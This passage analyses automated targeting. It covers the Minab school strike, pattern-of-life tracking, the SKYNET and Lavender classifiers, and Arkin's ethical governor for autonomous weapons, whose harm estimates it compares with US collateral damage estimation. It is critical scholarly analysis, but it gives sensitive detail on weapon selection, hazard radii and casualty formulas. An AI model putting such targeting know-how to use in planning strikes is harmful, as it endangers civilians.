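On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, US missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the city of Minab. According to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

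The school stood on land that was once part of a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* describes satellite images showing a single compound in 2013 and a fence between the school and the base by 2016. Images from 2018 showed bright paint and a football field, according to The Free Press Journal. The US targeting database still classified the site as military. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found that officers created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

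At least one analyst had noticed the change. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that the analyst noted it in a digital tool in 2019, but that the tool wasn't connected to the official targeting database. People reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database.

That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry. It holds both the US military's national target lists and its no-strike lists, so a wrong classification can put a protected building among the targets. The US Government Accountability Office said in 2020 that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies". Its planned replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and both systems are in use.

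Sources told CNN that the target-development software flagged records that needed re-verification, but that commanders in a hurry set the alerts aside (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, so fixed sites like the school were largely unverified. In JDL terms, an automated level 4 check detected a problem with the data but could not stop the strike.

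The role of artificial intelligence in the Minab school strike is disputed. Officials told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* repeats their account that Maven helped reduce hours of work on target lists to minutes. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Former military officials and others told Semafor that human mistakes throughout the targeting process were to blame, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike*. These accounts are partly compatible, because trusting software to catch errors it wasn't built to catch is also a human mistake. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that looks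 for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target.

Legal responsibility is also in dispute. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and the White House dismissed the finding. President Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States was to blame. The Pentagon had not released its report by October, and sources cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* expected it to stay unpublished until after the elections. Most of the detail about the databases therefore comes from anonymous officials.

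People approved this strike, and the missiles weren't autonomous weapons in the sense used here. But a governor that took its facts from the same database would have represented the site as a military facility, with no record of a school to trigger a prohibition. Open-world reasoning would not have blocked the attack either, because the database explicitly gave the site a false classification.

### Making old records expire

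One remedy is to reduce the certainty value λ as a record ages. If, for illustration, 2% of military sites changed their use each year, about 13% of seven-year-old records would be wrong (1 − 0.98^7 ≈ 0.13). If λ was 0.99 when an analyst last checked a site, it would fall below a threshold of 0.95 after about two years. The real rate probably varies a lot from place to place, and a force would have to estimate it from sites it had rechecked.

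A designer could also turn the re-verification alert into a prohibition:

TargetIsFixedSite AND NOT RecentlyVerified

Because of the NOT, this rule blocks an attack when nobody has recorded the date of the last check. It would also greatly hinder military operations. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. An earlier effort to update several thousand outdated targets in North Korea took more than a year, according to the Los Angeles Times. Commanders willing to ignore an alert might switch the prohibition off, unless it was among the rules that need two-key permission to change.

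The rule would also need a strict definition of "verified". Reviewers looked at the Minab building several times after 2019, and a system that counted each review as verification would have given the wrong classification a recent date. A strict definition would require the reviewer to confirm the site's current use from new images and to resolve any conflicting remarks in other systems. This would have helped in Minab only if the reviewer's software could have searched the tool containing the analyst's remarks.

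## Pattern-of-life analysis and context that builds up over time

Even a recently verified record describes a place at one moment, but some legal facts depend on what has happened there over hours or weeks. Arkin's 2009 prototype isn't designed for such facts, because it rebuilds its assertions for each proposed attack and applies the rules to that snapshot. The only exception is a target the system had already identified that has since surrendered or been wounded.

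Several of the law's questions need a longer record:

| Question | History it depends on |
|---|---|
| Is this building a school? | Whether children arrive in the morning and leave in the afternoon |
| Will civilians be near the target at noon? | When the market opens and when people go to pray |
| Has the fighting here stopped? | When each side last fired, and whether a ceasefire has begun |
| Is this farmer still taking part in hostilities? | When he buried the bomb and what he has done since |
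| Has this hospital lost its protection? | When someone gave a warning, and whether the misuse continued afterwards |

An engineer could add an assertion such as "building in use as a school this week" without changing the rule checker. Another component would then have to infer from past observations whether the assertion is true.

### How pattern-of-life analysis works

Pattern-of-life analysis infers who people are, or what a place is for, from a record of routines. It usually has five steps:

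1. Collect dated observations, such as drone video, radar detections or phone metadata (numbers, times and cell towers, but not what people said).
2. Join the observations into tracks, and link each track to a person, vehicle or phone.
3. Build a model of normal behaviour for that person, place or population.
4. Score behaviour by how unusual it is, or by how closely it resembles known examples.
5. Infer a status from the score, such as "courier" or "combatant".

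A common tracking method is the Kalman filter. It predicts an object's position from its last known position and speed, then corrects the prediction when a new detection arrives:

new estimate = prediction + K × (detection − prediction)

K is between 0 and 1, and is higher when the detection is more reliable than the prediction. If several objects are in view, the software also has to match detections to tracks. The Hungarian algorithm finds the matching with the smallest total distance between predictions and detections. Multiple-hypothesis tracking instead keeps several possible matchings until later detections make one more likely than the others.

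The model of normal behaviour can be as simple as a count of where a phone is at each hour of the day. A more elaborate option, the hidden Markov model, treats the day as a series of unobserved activities, such as "at home" or "at work", and estimates how likely each is to follow another. Anomaly detection gives high scores to behaviour that is improbable under the model, often using −log p, where p is the probability of what the sensors recorded. A man who is at home at 3 a.m. on 99 nights out of 100 gets a high score on the night he is out, whether he is moving weapons or taking a sick child to hospital.

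Similarity scoring needs examples of the people analysts want to find. Software converts each person's behaviour into a list of numbers, called features, and measures how far the list is from the average for known fighters. It could also use a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

### What one broken track does

The white van that the camera lost for 40 seconds was travelling at 40 km/h, so it could be up to about 440 metres from where it was lost when the camera finds it again. If another white van in that area has just left an arms depot and the tracker swaps the two, the depot will be recorded in the history of the clinic's van and the clinic in the history of the other.

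Every later step uses the wrong history. The model of each van's routine mixes two drivers' days, the clinic driver's similarity score rises, and the software may link his passengers to the depot as well. The tracker passes on what looks like one continuous track, so nothing in the data the later steps receive shows the error. An analyst could find the swap by going back to the video, if someone has kept it and the analyst has time.

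Small tracking errors also add up. Suppose a vehicle passes another one or goes under a bridge ten times a day, and the tracker stays on the right vehicle 98% of the time. The chance that a week-long track follows the same vehicle throughout is then about 24% (0.98^70).

Phone tracking follows the phone, whoever is carrying it. If a man borrows his cousin's phone, the tracking system links him to the cousin's history and records his movements as the cousin's until he returns it.

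### From "behaves like" to "is"

Some behaviour meets a legal test by itself. A man firing a mortar at soldiers, for example, is taking a direct part in hostilities, whoever he is. Most patterns of life are only correlated with the legally relevant fact. Fighters visit certain houses, travel at night and avoid using their own phones, but so do smugglers, relatives and journalists. Even an accurate record of such behaviour supports an inference about a person's status only if someone knows how common the behaviour is among civilians.

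The United States made this kind of inference without autonomous weapons in signature strikes, where people approve an attack on someone because the person's behaviour matches a pattern they associate with militants. They may not know the person's name. The US has admitted attacking people whose identities it didn't know, according to *Killer algorithms*, an opinion article in The Jordan Times that criticises the practice. Statewatch's *USA* summarises a 2014 news report that the National Security Agency (NSA) mainly used electronic surveillance, not human sources, to locate targets for drone strikes.

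Watching someone for a long time doesn't necessarily reveal who they are or what they are doing. In August 2021, a US drone crew followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours after seeing it at a building they associated with the Islamic State group. The crew thought the driver was loading explosives, but the containers probably held water. The strike killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The crew had interpreted each new stop in light of the earlier ones.

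### The figures in the SKYNET slides

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces 20 NSA slides from June 2012, with enough figures to check how well similarity scoring worked. The NSA was looking for al-Qaeda couriers among about 55 million "selectors" in Pakistan. A selector is an identifier such as a phone number, so the figure isn't a count of people, although Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* and others describe it as 55 million users. The software used 80 features. The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist* (2015), drawing on another presentation, reported that signs of interest included frequently swapping SIMs or handsets, only receiving calls, and taking overnight trips.

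The NSA's analysts had seven known courier phones. They withheld one at a time, trained the software on the other six, and tested whether it could pick out the missing one from 100,000 random selectors, which they assumed didn't belong to couriers. With the threshold set to find half the couriers, a method based on distance from the couriers' average wrongly flagged 20% of the random selectors. A random forest wrongly flagged 0.18%. Adding training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" reduced this to 0.008%. For the whole population, the two lower rates give:

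- 0.18% × 55 million = 99,000 false alarms
- 0.008% × 55 million = 4,400 false alarms.

The chance that a flagged person is a courier depends on the number of real couriers, which the slides don't give. The table shows this chance for three assumed numbers of couriers, with the software finding half of them in each case.

| Real courier phones | Found | Share of flags that are right, at 0.18% | At 0.008% |
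|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 53% |

Even at the lower rate, Pakistan would need about 167,000 courier phones for a flag to be right 95% of the time.

The rates are uncertain. In a test with 100,000 selectors, 0.008% is eight false alarms, so chance alone could put the number of false alarms among 55 million selectors anywhere between about 1,900 and 8,700. Detecting half of seven couriers means detecting three or four, which is compatible with a true detection rate of anything from about 10% to 90%. The analysts also kept only selectors with "interesting" travel patterns as extra training examples, so the classifier learned partly from phones chosen for the behaviour it was supposed to discover. Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group called the training data insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation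 inadequate, according to SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people*.

However, the NSA didn't have to act on every flag. The slides show that analysts ranked the selectors and examined the top 500, of which 21 were already under surveillance. A random 500 would have included fewer than one. This is fairly good evidence that the software found people the NSA was interested in, but those people are a much broader group than couriers. The Intercept notes that the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's own intelligence service.

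The highest-scoring selector that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and his job required him to meet the people that couriers meet. The similarity score may therefore have reflected his movements accurately. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied. He already had a watch-list number, so the label seems to have come from an earlier file rather than SKYNET. But anyone who trusted that file would have counted his high score as a success for SKYNET.

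The program's purpose remains disputed. Benton's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* summarises a commentary that connected the slides with a remark by Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, that "we kill people based on metadata". Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that the algorithm more likely had an advisory role, with human analysts making the final decisions. An NSA overview described in ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015) lists "analytic triage" as one of the program's three processes, which fits his view. Couriers can also be more useful alive, as when the CIA found bin Laden by following one. The NSA declined to explain how it used the results, which are labelled preliminary in the slides. The slides support the calculation of false alarms but contain no evidence that any false alarm led to a death.

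### Lavender

The Israeli military has used a system called Lavender in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In April 2024, the news outlets +972 and Local Call published testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, as *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) recounts. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and being "a stamp of approval". According to the passage quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), the check was mainly to confirm that the target was male. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 people in about 206 hours.

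Taylor Kate Woodcock, a legal researcher, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, published a paper on Lavender in June 2026. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about the paper, they describe a system that gives each person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. It uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which the software has a few confirmed militants as examples and no confirmed civilians. If the confirmed cases are a random sample of all militants, a classifier trained to separate them from everyone else estimates:

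p(confirmed | data) = c × p(militant | data)

Here c is the share of all militants that intelligence has already confirmed. Someone has to estimate c to convert the classifier's score into the probability that a man is a militant. Suppose the classifier gives a man a score of 0.09. If intelligence has confirmed 10% of militants, he has a 90% chance of being one, but if it has confirmed 30%, the chance is 30%. It is also doubtful that the confirmed militants are a random sample, as the method assumes, because militants who use monitored phones are easier to confirm than those who don't.

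The officers said that an internal check had found errors in about 10% of cases. That would be about 3,700 of 37,000 people, but nobody has independently audited the figure. The error rate may also depend on where the military set the threshold. Rehak says that when aircraft were available and the day's targets had run out, the military lowered the threshold until it had enough new ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of people scoring above 80 are militants, that 50% of those scoring between 60 and 80 are, and that the two groups are the same size. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 would then raise the error rate from 10% to 30%. A military that lowers the threshold to get more targets is setting τ by the number of bombs available, when τ is supposed to reflect how bad it would be to kill a civilian.

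The Israeli military disputes this account. In June 2024 it described Lavender as a database for organising and cross-referencing intelligence, and said that being listed did not make someone a lawful target and that its data tools "do not generate orders for strikes". According to Tweakers' *Israël gebruikt AI om doelen in Gaza te selecteren*, it had earlier told CNN that its systems were tools for analysts, who had to verify each target themselves. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that Israel has likened the system to a glorified Excel sheet. A ranked spreadsheet could still have the effect the officers describe if people approve each row in 20 seconds. The main disagreement is over how carefully people checked the targets, and outsiders would need the military's records to settle it.

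Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concluded that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. It also examined Israeli military publications that described linking people to armed groups through shared chat groups or repeated changes of phone or address. It cautioned that Lavender's exact inputs weren't fully accessible. If Lavender does use such signs, the war itself will have raised many civilians' scores, since people who flee change addresses and borrow phones.

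Woodcock and Rehak conclude that the way Israel used Lavender systematically violated the law, partly because 20 seconds isn't enough to verify a target. They rely on journalists who used anonymous sources and had access to classified documents, so their paper doesn't independently confirm the figures. TRT Haber, Turkey's state news channel, relays a later +972 investigation in *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi*. According to this account, when the military killed someone the software had marked, it recorded that person as a terrorist, which made the software's errors impossible to check. Training the software on these records as new confirmed cases would cause it to repeat its mistakes, though there is no evidence that the military did so.

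Pattern-of-life data can help an attacker find a time when no civilians are near a target. In Gaza, however, a related system called "Where's Daddy?" reportedly alerted the Israeli military when a marked man had gone home, often at night, when his family was there too.

### Rules about the past

A governor could use histories directly if engineers wrote its rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Three operators cover most of the examples in this section:

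- once[30] A: A was true at some moment in the last 30 minutes
- historically[30] A: A was true at every moment in the last 30 minutes
- A since B: B became true at some point, and A has been true from then until now.

A ceasefire rule could forbid attacks while "(NOT HostileFire) since CeasefireBegan" is true. Under this rule, a single stray shot would end the protection for everyone, so lawyers would have to define what ends a ceasefire.

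The requirement "no civilians seen for 30 minutes" becomes this prohibition:

once[30] CivilianSeenNearTarget

The software only has to store the time of the latest sighting, so the rule is easy to run. But it is false if the camera spent the half hour pointing somewhere else, and the attack may then go ahead. A second prohibition could deal with this:

NOT historically[30] AreaObserved

The usual definition of "historically" covers only moments since the record began, so a drone that arrived five minutes ago and has watched the area ever since would pass a 30-minute test. The engineer also needs a rule requiring that the watch began at least 30 minutes ago.

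With all three rules in place, the system knows that it watched for half an hour and detected no civilians. This is an absence of observation, not an absence of people. Suppose that a woman enters a house at 8:00 and stays inside. At 8:31 her last sighting is too old to count, and the rule permits an attack on the house. A rule using "since" would remember her:

(NOT SeenLeaving) since SeenEntering

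This keeps the prohibition in force until she comes out, but it requires the tracker to recognise her. If the tracker mistakes another woman leaving the house for her, the prohibition ends while she is still inside. The rule also doesn't cover anyone who was indoors before the drone arrived.

An observer may learn little from watching a house for 30 minutes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a family is home, and that when they are, someone comes outside at random, once every three hours on average. If the family is home, the chance of seeing nobody for 30 minutes is e^(−0.5/3), or about 85%. By Bayes' rule, seeing nobody in that time lowers the probability that they are home only from 50% to about 46%. Lowering it to 5% would take nearly nine hours, assuming the family would keep coming out at the same rate. If they were asleep during those hours, the footage would reveal almost nothing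 about whether they were inside.

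## Estimating and limiting harm to civilians

The rule of proportionality allows an attack on a lawful target even if civilians may be nearby, as long as the expected harm to them isn't excessive. After a target passes the rule check, Arkin's prototype has to estimate how many people a strike would hurt, look for ways to reduce that number, and decide whether the remaining harm is acceptable.

### Choosing a weapon and a release position

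The researchers gave their simulated drone four weapons: a chain gun, Hellfire missiles and two types of 500-pound guided bomb, the GBU-12 and GBU-38. The algorithm for choosing among them is, in plain pseudocode:

```
start with the weapon most likely to destroy the target

repeat:
    for each release position from which it would do so:
        if the strike would break a prohibition:
            discard the position
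        else:
            estimate the harm
    keep the position with the least harm

    if there is one, and its harm is acceptable for this target:
        return this weapon and position
    else if a weaker weapon is left:
        switch to it
    else:
        return failure (do not fire)
```

The governor checks the prohibitions again at this stage because a blast can reach protected places even when the target is far enough away from them to pass the first check. A truck near a hospital may pass that check, but a bomb that lands on the side of the truck nearer the hospital would still damage the building.

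To estimate harm, the software draws circles around the point of impact. These are the figures for three of the weapons against a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Chance of destroying the convoy | Radius for killing or injuring combatants | Radius for noncombatants | Radius for damaging buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
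| GBU-12 | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

Arkin and colleagues call these values hypothetical. Bomb fragments are as dangerous to soldiers as to civilians, so the doubled radius for noncombatants is presumably a safety margin.

The algorithm adds up damage to buildings and casualties among noncombatants, combatants and friendly forces, and calls the total "carnage". The legal rule counts only harm to civilians and civilian property, so dead enemy soldiers don't count against an attack. Arkin and colleagues don't say how much a damaged building should count relative to a death, although this could change which position has the lowest total.

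A second table determines whether the lowest total is acceptable. The answer depends on the target's "military necessity", a priority from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each cell shows whether the governor may allow the attack at that level of collateral damage:

| Necessity | None | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
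| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Arkin and colleagues describe these values as purely hypothetical too. They don't define "low", "medium" or "high" as a number of casualties.

### The convoy, the hospital and the taxi

In the second test scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy in a kill zone. A hospital is a short distance to the west, a heavily populated apartment building is to the north, and a parked taxi is to the south. The drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. The convoy passes the rule check. Because there are no high-priority targets in the area, the convoy's military necessity is 2, which permits only low collateral damage.

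The search begins with the GBU-12. Some release positions would damage the hospital, and the governor discards them because attacking hospitals is prohibited. No such prohibition covers the apartment building, but damaging it would cause more harm than the table allows at level 2, so the search continues until it finds a position that damages neither building. No position avoids civilian casualties, and the one the governor selects may kill the people in the taxi. The governor counts this as low collateral damage and permits the attack.

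The algorithm never evaluates the Hellfires because it returns the first weapon with an acceptable result, even if a weaker one would kill no civilians. The Hellfire's 20-foot radius would probably have spared the taxi, but the missiles are less likely to destroy the convoy. If each has an independent 20% chance of destroying it, all four together have a chance of about 59% (1 − 0.8^4), compared with 90% for a single bomb. Commanders would disagree about whether to accept the lower chance to spare the taxi, but under the duty to take precautions, someone should at least compare the two options.

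The governor also can't delay an attack, because its search doesn't include different attack times. For example, it can't represent a drone crew's choice to hold fire until a bus has crossed a bridge. Waiting could spare civilians if the taxi drove off in two minutes or the convoy moved on to an empty stretch of road.

To reach the convoy, the bomb has to land within 1,000 feet of it. If the apartment building is also within 1,000 feet of the convoy, its residents will be inside the 2,000-foot noncombatant radius wherever in that range the bomb lands. Arkin and colleagues don't give the distances, but they describe the building as near the convoy and report low casualties. The estimator therefore seems to have treated people inside an undamaged building as safe, which may be too optimistic if they are standing at the windows.

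### How much depends on the population figure

The governor can count a taxi because the drone's sensors can detect it. They can't detect most people indoors, so the governor needs a figure for how many people are inside, and its estimate of civilian harm can be no more accurate than that figure.

A circle with a radius of 2,000 feet (610 metres) covers π × 0.61² ≈ 1.17 square kilometres. At 1,000 people per square kilometre, it contains about 1,170 people. The GBU-12's radius is 100 times the Hellfire's, so its circle has 10,000 times the area.

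| People per square kilometre | Inside the GBU-12's circle | Inside the Hellfire's circle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 117 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,170 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 11,700 | 1 |

If "low" collateral damage meant at most five casualties, and everyone inside the circle counted as one, the GBU-12 would be acceptable only where there were at most about four people per square kilometre. The choice of release position would hardly matter in a town, while in the countryside an error in the population figure could determine whether the weapon was acceptable. If a map gave three people per square kilometre but seasonal workers had raised the number to 30, the estimate would be about four casualties instead of 35.

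An average population density that is correct for a district can still be wrong for the circle around a target. Census figures usually record where people live, but at noon many of them are at schools, offices and markets. A full mosque may hold more people than the surrounding square kilometre of houses. A better estimate needs to account for each building's use and the time of day.

### The US military's five levels

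US forces use a standard procedure, collateral damage estimation, to predict the civilian harm an attack may cause before a commander approves it. The latest edition available to the public appears to be the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2009 edition, published the same year as the description of Arkin's prototype, replaced a 2007 manual, so the military already had such a method when his group made up its tables. The military has revised the method since, and a syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) for the course that qualifies analysts cites an edition from July 2024.

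The method begins with a large hazard area around the target. If the analyst finds no civilians or protected objects inside it, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst goes to the next level, which usually has a smaller hazard area but more restrictions on the weapon.

| Level | Basis of the hazard area | What a "low" estimate allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One radius meant to cover almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory | Almost any conventional weapon |
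| 2 | The largest radius among precision-guided weapons | Precision-guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular warhead, fuze and means of delivery | That combination, or for guided weapons a warhead with a smaller radius |
| 4 | The strength of nearby buildings, usually with a warhead that explodes underground or inside the target | The chosen weapon, usually with a delayed fuze |
| 5 | The hazard area from level 3 or 4, with a count of the people in it | An attack whose estimated casualties don't exceed a set number |

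Before any of this, someone must have positively identified the target and confirmed that it is a valid military target under the rules of engagement. If not, the process stops.

The radius of the hazard area combines the reach of the warhead with the error in hitting the target. That error has two sources. The weapon may miss its aimpoint, and the coordinates of the target may be wrong. Let CE90 be the distance within which 90% of weapons land from their aimpoint, and TLE90 the corresponding distance for the coordinates. The total error is:

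TE90 = √(CE90² + TLE90²)

If the two distances are 6 and 8 metres, the total error is 10 metres. The tables generally use the least accurate guidance system available for a given precision warhead, which makes the circles larger and the estimate more cautious.

At levels 1 to 3, the edge of the hazard area is where a standing person in a summer uniform on open ground has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. People just outside it are therefore still at risk. If 50 people stood just beyond the edge, nearly five could be seriously wounded in the worst case, and the analyst would still report "low".

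Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors, where walls give some protection from fragments, and uses the risk of structural damage instead. The governor seems to have treated the apartment building in a similar way. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the protection varies with the walls and windows, and that debris thrown by a blast has been a significant hazard in real operations.

### Counting the casualties

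At level 5, the analyst estimates casualties for each building or outdoor area affected:

casualties = (affected floor area / 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

Areas are in square feet, and density is the number of people per 1,000 square feet. The density table has rows for uses such as houses, schools, hospitals, restaurants and stadiums, and columns for day, night and occasional events such as religious holidays. Each regional command is responsible for its own area's figures. The public edition contains only a blank form.

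The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25. For a guided bomb with a delayed fuze, a building gets a factor of 0.25 if it touches only the outer half of the hazard radius, and 1 if any part of it reaches the inner half. Outdoor areas always get 1.

In an invented example, an apartment building has four floors of 100 by 50 feet each, or 20,000 square feet in total. Half of the building lies in the hazard area, so the affected floor area is 10,000 square feet. The building holds one person per 1,000 square feet by day and four at night.

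| Position of the building | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the outer half | 3 (rounded up from 2.5) | 10 |
| One corner in the inner half | 10 | 40 |

Moving the aimpoint a few metres could quadruple the estimate, even though the danger to most residents would barely change. This is a drawback of using only two casualty factors, which keeps the calculation simple enough to do by hand.

The analyst compares the result with the casualty cut-off value, a number set in the rules of engagement. If the cut-off were five, the building in the outer half would lead to the restriction "Day attack only". If a corner of the building were in the inner half, the estimate would exceed the cut-off both day and night, and the decision would go to the secretary of defense or the president, unless they had delegated it. Unlike Arkin's algorithm, the US method can compare attacks at different times.

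The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from US doctrine in 2018, according to the trade publication Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the publication that some such number is needed as a "forcing mechanism" to make officials discuss, before an operation begins, how much civilian harm is acceptable. That is also a good argument for the governor's table, because someone has to choose the values in it.

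Some of the method's default assumptions are more cautious than the prototype's. An analyst must count every building in the hazard area unless it is clearly uninhabitable. People in a facility that serves both military and civilian purposes count as civilians unless intelligence shows otherwise. If it is unclear whether human shields are there voluntarily, the analyst must treat them as protected. In all these cases missing information raises the estimate, whereas in the prototype a cemetery or clinic missing from the database makes an attack easier to approve.

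### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff list several things that the method doesn't cover:

- civilians whose presence nobody can predict, such as people walking past or driving through
- weapons that malfunction
- secondary explosions, for instance when a bomb hits an ammunition store
- differences in terrain, although flat open ground can make the hazard radius significantly larger than the published one.

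Of the method's gaps, its omission of passers-by matters most for an autonomous weapon. The method can include a parked taxi if the analyst knows it is there, but not one that turns into the street after the analyst has finished. The Joint Chiefs call collateral damage estimates "perishable" for such reasons. An analyst who can't find images less than 90 days old must tell the commander about the additional risk. A drone overhead has newer images, and the governor's ability to recalculate just before weapon release would be an advantage, provided the governor can detect the taxi.

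The method also isn't mandatory for guns that fire directly at their targets, including tank guns, machine guns and aircraft guns of up to 105 mm. The Joint Chiefs reason that the danger from these comes from where the rounds land, not from the explosive effect of the warhead. The exempt weapons include the 105 mm gun carried by the AC-130, the type of aircraft that attacked the Kunduz hospital two months before this edition came out. The legal rules of distinction and proportionality still apply to such weapons, but the standard method wasn't designed for cases like a ground robot with a machine gun.

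Troops under time pressure can use a shorter version, called field estimation. The Joint Chiefs describe it as a "degraded mode" that carries more risk and typically omits the level 4 analysis, and they want a certified analyst in the chain of approval. An autonomous weapon that made its own estimate seconds before firing would be doing something similar to field estimation, but without the analyst.

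### How estimates compare with actual harm

There seems to be no systematic comparison of the US military's estimates with the casualties that followed. Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data* reports that a Joint Staff study called for one in 2010 and a follow-on study repeated the call in 2018. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote the 2018 study, told Defense Daily that such statistics were practical and necessary, given "differences we observe between predicted and actual collateral damage outcomes". The Pentagon maintains that its process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes.

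Lewis has studied the subject for years, so his remark is good evidence that the estimates are inaccurate, but it doesn't establish by how much or in which direction. The errors may go both ways. Defense Daily quotes an argument that correcting overestimates would give forces more freedom to act, while correcting underestimates would protect civilians.

Better hazard circles would fix only part of the problem. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes, each estimated to cause no civilian casualties. It hits the right target and harms no civilians in 95 strikes, but in each of the other five it hits a family home and kills eight people. The estimates miss 40 deaths. Enlarging every circle would restrict all 100 strikes without saving any of those 40 people, because they were inside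 the buildings that were struck.

The school in Minab is an example of this. At a hypothetical density of 10 children per 1,000 square feet, a 10,000-square-foot school would add 100 children to a daytime estimate. If the database lists the building as a military facility, the estimate leaves them out, and a more accurate blast model would not correct that.

Establishing the actual harm can also take years. In August 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War (2026), was still updating its reports to Congress on civilian casualties from operations in 2018 and 2023. A force that waited for final numbers would be correcting its tables with evidence from an earlier war. If it used the early numbers, it would probably miss deaths discovered later.

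Software already does much of the arithmetic. The Pentagon told Defense Daily that the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine had absorbed an older program, DCiDE, and made the process more streamlined and automated. This should reduce measurement and multiplication errors. But it does not test the population tables or casualty factors, and analysts may have less reason to question a figure that appears instantly.

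### Why the estimate doesn't settle proportionality

The casualty formula has no term for military advantage, so it covers only one side of the comparison the law requires. An attack expected to kill eight civilians might fall below the cut-off and still be excessive if the target is a lone sentry. If the attack would stop a rocket battery about to fire on a city, it might be lawful even with an estimate of 20 deaths, which could exceed the cut-off. The cut-off determines who decides on the attack, and that person must still make the legal judgement.

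The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders not to treat the values in a collateral damage estimate as "ground truth" or "an exact science". They list other considerations that may outweigh the estimate, including the operation's objectives and the risk to friendly forces, and say the method should not be the only reason to delay or prevent an attack on a lawful target. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), similarly presents collateral damage estimation as a tool to support decisions rather than a restrictive framework.

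In a governor, a number from the estimator can stop an attack by itself, which these documents advise against. One could defend this as a safety feature, since a force is free to be stricter than the law and a refusal by the governor doesn't directly kill civilians. The greater concern is an estimate that falls in a permissible cell, because the weapon then fires without anyone having weighed that particular attack.

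The main argument for a fixed table is consistency. Governors given the same inputs reach the same result, whereas two commanders given the same estimate may decide differently, and one commander may decide differently after losing soldiers that morning. Lawyers can also read a table of 20 cells before the mission and object to any of them. Investigators can later look up which cell permitted a strike, but a commander's account of what seemed excessive at the time is hard to check. The Joint Chiefs value consistency too, and want their method to be simple and repeatable across all commands.

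This is a strong argument for standardising the harm estimate, but a weaker one for standardising the decision, because the table's inputs are loosely defined. The taxi might contain only a driver, or a driver and four passengers, and since "low" has no number attached, nobody can tell from the table whether five deaths would qualify. An officer who wants to strike can also make medium damage permissible by raising the target's necessity from 2 to 3. The software would apply the table correctly in both cases, but the disagreement would now be about the labels, where it is harder to see. Defining the levels in numbers and recording who set the necessity, and why, would solve much of this problem.

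### Does the table codify "excessive"?

The table does not codify the legal judgement, because in several places its results differ significantly from those a reasonable commander would reach with the same information.

At level 5, even high collateral damage is permissible, and "high" has no upper limit. The search still looks for the position with the least harm, but if the least harmful strike available would kill 5,000 people, the table permits it just as it would permit one that would kill 50. Only a separate prohibition could stop the attack. No legal standard works this way, since harm can be excessive however valuable the target is. At level 1 the table forbids any harm, which is stricter than the law but harmless as a policy. Levels 3 and 4 have identical results.

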